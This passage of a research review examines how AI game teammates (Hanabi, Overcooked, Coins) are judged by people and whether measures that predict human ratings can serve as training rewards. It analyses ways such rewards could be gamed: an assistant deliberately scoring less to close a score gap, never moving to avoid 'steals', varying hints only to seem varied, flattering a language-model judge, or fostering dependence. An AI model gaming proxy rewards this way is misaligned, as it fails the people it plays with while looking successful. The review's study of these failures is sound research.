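The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the teamwork rating. An asterisk marks a correlation that could easily be chance.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
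|---|---|---|
| Score with the human participant | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with agents trained by the same method | not available | 0.23 |
| Score with agents of other kinds | 0.37 | 0.05* |
| Variety of moves | −0.09* | 0.30 |
| Variety of responses to the partner's moves | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| How much one player's move tells you about the other's next move | 0.52 | 0.33 |
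| Using the same move for the same situation regardless of context | −0.03* | −0.22 |
| Discarding a card it should know is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card it should know is unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06* |
| Playing a card it should know is playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The score people achieved with an agent only weakly predicted how they rated it. Based on the squared correlation, scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings across all eight agents and 4% without the random agent.

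Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's scores with other programs can predict a person's rating of the agent better than that person's own score with it. The comparison is not quite fair, because a participant's score comes from a few games and includes the luck of the deal, which weakens its correlation with any other measure. Each score with other programs is a single value per agent, averaged over many games.

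Having 241 participants makes each agent's average rating more reliable, but the comparison still covers only seven agents besides the random one, and many measures could put seven agents in roughly the right order by chance. The highest correlation in the table comes from fitting a curve that rises and then falls, which is easier to fit to so few agents than a straight line. The finding that score is only weakly linked to rating is therefore better supported than the ranking of the other measures.

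The positive correlation for playing unplayable cards shows how these figures can mislead. The random agent lost so quickly that it rarely had enough information to establish that a card was unplayable. It therefore made few of these mistakes by the study's definition, but people still rated it lowest.

The Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people do not dislike learned partners in general. Other-Play and a related agent, Any-Play, scored best with unfamiliar programs but did worse than the Off-Belief agents with people, in both points and ratings. Unlike in the first study, people rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally. This may be because the larger study included many complete beginners, and beginners in the first study had not minded Other-Play either.

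*The Convention Gap* gives one reason why games between programs can be a poor guide to play with people. It compares how often played cards fail with how often they should fail based only on the literal content of the hints. Cards played by human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than expected, because people also read meaning into which hint a partner chose and when. The difference was −0.6 points for pairs of rule-based programs, which mostly played cards that were certain to fit.

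The cards people played had a similar literal risk with each of three AI partners, at 38% to 41%, but the share that actually failed ranged from 14.4% to 34.4% across partners. Two people made over half of the human plays, but the agents that reasoned about a hint's purpose also had an advantage when the same person played with different agents.

The partner that scores highest is sometimes also the one people prefer. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* reports a test with 66 people in which three partners averaged scores of 476, 370 and 356, and 48 people chose the top scorer as their favourite. The score gap was large enough for players to notice. They may also have liked the top scorer because it predicted what they were about to do, and those predictions would have raised its score.

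### A partner that takes the best targets

In Hanabi, a player can't easily tell how much each partner contributed. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used a game that shows both individual scores and the team's total on the screen. A person and an assistant move around a circular arena catching targets worth up to 15 points. The arena holds at most 5 targets in one version and 15 in the other.

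The researchers wrote five assistants by hand and tested them with 287 people. Each person played one round with each of two assistants, rated them and chose a favourite, then did the same in the other version of the game. The percentages show how often people chose each assistant over the other one they had played with.

| Assistant | What it does | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
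|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Pursues the best targets regardless of the player | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the player is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stays in the half of the arena away from the player | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before choosing its next target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for low-value targets | 67% | 44% |

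When targets were scarce, teams with the Ignorant assistant scored highest, closely followed by teams with Omit. When there were many targets, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, though that difference could be due to chance. Leaving the player's targets alone therefore did little harm to the team's score, and people liked it far more.

People also often did not choose the assistant they personally scored most with. When there were few targets, they scored most with Delay but chose it only half the time. When there were many, they scored most with Bottom-Feeder but chose it 44% of the time.

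To find out what did matter, Mayer and colleagues fitted a model of each choice between assistants $X$ and $Y$:

$$\ln \frac{P(X)}{P(Y)} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k (x_k - y_k)$$

Here $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the values of measure $k$ for the two assistants, and $\beta_k$ is the weight that best fits people's choices. The measures included both players' scores, the gap between them, and "steals" (targets the assistant caught after the player had started towards them).

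A larger gap in scores made people less likely to choose an assistant, and falling behind it seemed to bother them more than getting ahead. Steals also put people off when targets were scarce. The scores themselves had no clear effect, but the model calculates the gap from those same two scores, so it can't fully separate the gap's effect from theirs. People might also mind a gap less if the screen showed only the team's total.

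These measures predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. People's ratings predicted 84% with few targets and 81% with many. The ratings' higher accuracy is not very surprising, because the same people gave the ratings and made the choices at about the same time, and someone who has just said that one assistant was more fun will probably choose it.

### Warmth, competence and cooperation

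In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied a two-player game called Coins. Each player has a colour, and coins of both colours appear in a small room. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

In training, the researchers rewarded some agents only for their own points and others for both players' points. They also made clumsy versions by replacing about half of an agent's moves. People played one-minute rounds with the agents, rated their warmth and competence, and said which they preferred.

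Across three studies with 501 people in total, these impressions predicted preferences better than points did. In the first study, the player's score accounted for about 36% of the variation in preferences and the impressions for 44%. When the researchers changed the rules so that nobody could lose points, the figures were 21% and 50%.

In the third study, people played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Each extra point of perceived warmth on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds that they would keep the agent. Perceived competence made no clear difference.

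In the first two studies, people tended to prefer partners they considered less competent. McKee and colleagues did not expect this and left the reason open. It may be partly because people preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the capable one, which was better at taking their coins. A player may be better off when an agent with the wrong goal is less capable of pursuing it.

Warmth may matter less in a game where teammates can't take points from each other. In Coins, people who call a partner cold may partly mean that it took their coins. Even so, some people disliked a partner that was too generous. One said the generosity made them feel bad, so they tried not to take many of the partner's points.

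Biswas and colleagues found that the score in Overcooked can hide a lack of teamwork even when no people are playing. Two kinds of agent each scored 120 in Counter Circuit when playing with copies of themselves, but one pair averaged 10.23 useful handovers and the other only 1.82. With a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter, the best agents still earned some points but made far fewer useful handovers than the kitchen allowed, and two others ignored the onions completely.

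### Using a predictor of preference as a reward

Siu and colleagues suggest turning their 2025 results into a training reward. A designer would combine the agent's score with measures such as variety of moves and avoidance of obvious mistakes, using the correlations from those results to help set the weights. Training with this reward would need no human players. The researchers are cautious about using it outside Hanabi, since varied moves may please a Hanabi player but annoy someone working on an assembly line.

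The correlations come from agents that nobody had trained to raise these measures, so by Goodhart's law they may not hold for an agent trained to do so. The random agent already shows how the link between variety and rating can fail. When the line is fitted without it, each unit of variety adds about 27 rating points. The random agent had a variety of 2.91 and one Off-Belief agent had 2.82, so the line predicts that people would rate the random agent about 2.5 points higher, but they gave the random agent the lowest rating of all.

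Adding the score to the reward would rule out completely random play, but the agent could still confuse its human partner. Suppose two hints are equally useful for winning. An agent rewarded for variety could alternate between them for no other reason and without changing the score, while its partner tried to work out what the change meant.

Rewarding an agent for playing cards it knows are playable could also backfire. The agent might wait for complete information and use up the team's few hints. Human pairs often play cards that are only probably safe, because they trust that their partner gave a hint for a reason. This reward could train an agent not to do that.

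The measures from the target-catching game are just as easy to exploit. If the player scores 40 points and the assistant 60, the assistant can close the gap by scoring 20 fewer points. It can also avoid all steals by never moving.

Siu and colleagues found smaller problems in their own data. The measures overlap so much that the researchers could not fit a stable model using all of them. Something else the three best agents share might explain their ratings, in which case making another agent's moves more varied would not improve its rating. Every agent except the random one discarded known playable cards on at most 0.5% of turns, so the estimate that a rise of one percentage point in such discards lowers the rating by 9 points goes beyond anything those agents did.

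Biswas and colleagues trained three kinds of Overcooked agent on a measure of this kind, adding 0.3 times the number of useful handovers to the reward. Handovers increased and the game score stayed about the same. But they did not test the new agents with people, who may not find them any more helpful. For example, an agent standing next to a pot could put an onion on the counter for the player to carry over, and the handover would still count as useful.

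A direct test would train several versions of the same Hanabi agent. One would learn only from the score, and others would also get a small, medium or large reward for the chosen measure. Another would use a different measure that had predicted preferences about equally well. New participants would then play with the versions without knowing which was which.

The researchers should write down the expected result in advance. For example, the 2025 data suggest that an agent that plays a known playable card on 13% of turns instead of 10% would be rated about 1.9 points higher for teamwork. If ratings rise by roughly that much, the measure still works when the agent is trained on it, at least at that reward strength. If they don't change, the original correlation probably came from something else. If they rise with a small reward and fall with a large one, the measure stops working at some reward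 strength between the two.

Such a test would need many players. If we assume that individual ratings vary by about 8 points, detecting a difference of 1.9 would take around 280 ratings for each version. That is far less work than having people judge millions of training games, but most studies of this kind have fewer than 100 participants.

### What a rating leaves out

Players' ratings after a game, which a designer could use instead of these measures, are also a proxy. They record an opinion at one moment, in answer to questions the researcher chose.

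The sessions are usually short. Zhang and colleagues had people play one 200-step game with each of six partners, and the whole experiment typically took 34 minutes. A player may need longer than that to notice that a partner keeps taking the interesting jobs. Novelty could also make a first session with an AI teammate more enjoyable than later ones.

First impressions can also be too harsh. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams spent three sessions with a supposed AI that a hidden person controlled. People initially rated it lower than a partner they knew was human, but the difference almost disappeared by the third session. The early ratings partly reflected what people expected of an AI.

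People also change how they play. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an Overcooked experiment in which the team's score stayed steady over repeated games while people delivered a growing share of the dishes. From the score alone, we can't tell whether they were enjoying the game more or making up for a partner that did too little.

The result of a game can affect ratings of the partner too. Over 21 games reported in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), average trust in the AI teammate was 3.36 among people who won and 2.44 among the rest. Some of this difference may be fair, since a better teammate wins more often, but an unlucky deal in Hanabi could make the same partner look less trustworthy.

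Asking people to choose between two partners doesn't show whether they want either. Participants in the target-catching game had to pick one, even if they would rather have played alone. McKee and colleagues let people choose to play alone, and *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* describes a plan to ask about that option as well.

Most participants are paid to play a game they didn't choose, so they may put up with a partner that would make an ordinary player quit. Paying them for points can also push them towards a high-scoring partner, although players in the 2025 Hanabi study still gave the score only limited weight.

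Better questionnaires can solve part of the problem. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires using three studies with 409 people. One measures how cooperative a partner was in a single session, and the other measures whether the person felt part of a team, a feeling that may take longer to develop. Both distinguished between better and worse partners, and researchers can also use them to compare AI partners with human ones.

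Language-model teammates add another difficulty to testing because they can talk. In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026), people generally found the agents helpful and enjoyed working with them. But participants also asked for less excessive praise, and some had to give detailed instructions because the agent didn't understand the game well enough.

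Qian and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask players whether the teammate was encouraging and polite. An agent trained to score well on that question might give more of the praise that the other study's participants wanted less of. Qian and colleagues also checked how well their language-model judge agreed with people's ratings across five types of player. That check is useful, but the agreement could break down once an agent learns what the judge rates highly.

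A person can also prefer something that does them no good. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person next time, even when the AI's support was no better. A game assistant could have the same effect if it made matches easier and the player gradually stopped enjoying them without it. Asking players only which partner they wanted next would not reveal this.

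### A test procedure

No measurement avoids all these problems, but a test can combine several with different weaknesses. The table lists six steps and the studies that came closest to doing each one.

| Step | Who did it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out some measures from training | Siu and colleagues in 2021, Siu and colleagues in 2025, McKee and colleagues, and Biswas and colleagues in their test with people | Most of these agents had trained on points, so the tests say little about rewards meant to represent the player |
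| Include a partner trained on a rival proxy | McKee and colleagues compared selfish and generous rewards | They did not compare two attempts to capture the same player's wishes |
| Let people play freely before they play for score | Yu and colleagues, in Overcooked | The participants were still volunteers in an experiment |
| Ask what people want before and after | Gao and colleagues asked about goals before the matches | They did not ask afterwards whether those goals had changed |
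| Vary the strength of optimisation | Gao and colleagues did this in simulation, and McKee and colleagues tested clumsy agents with people | Neither tested several strengths of a helping reward with people |
| Retest after weeks | *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* describes a month-long experiment | It studied conversations with a chatbot, not a game |

In the Honor of Kings test, the players' ratings were the main held-out measure. A future test could also record whether people invite the assistant to another match when nobody is paying them.

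The rival proxy should be a serious alternative. For the Honor of Kings assistant, it could reward keeping the player company and give no credit for kills. If players liked both assistants equally, the improvement could not be attributed to the table of kills and assists. Players should also be able to choose no assistant.

Players start with free play because instructions and payments influence what they want. A player who normally spends the match protecting a friend may stop once the researcher asks for a high score. During free play, the researcher can see whether the assistant helps the player protect the friend or keeps steering them towards fights.

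Before the first match, the researcher should ask players an open question such as "What would make this a good game for you?" The researcher can show them a list of goals afterwards, so that it doesn't shape their first answer. After playing, people should say whether they got what they wanted and whether they now want something else. Their answers could show whether their goals drifted towards whatever the assistant provides.

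The researcher should then repeat these questions with assistants trained at several strengths, including one with no reward for helping. Testing only the version that did best in simulation would hide any point where more training starts to make things worse for people. The researcher should also vary the order of the assistants between players, because players improve with practice.

For the retest, some players would keep the assistant for several weeks while others played with the original agent. Both groups would then try each partner again and play alone. If only the first group had come to prefer the assistant, the researcher could compare the two groups' enjoyment and how well they played alone. That would help distinguish an assistant that people had learned to use well from one they had merely come to depend on.
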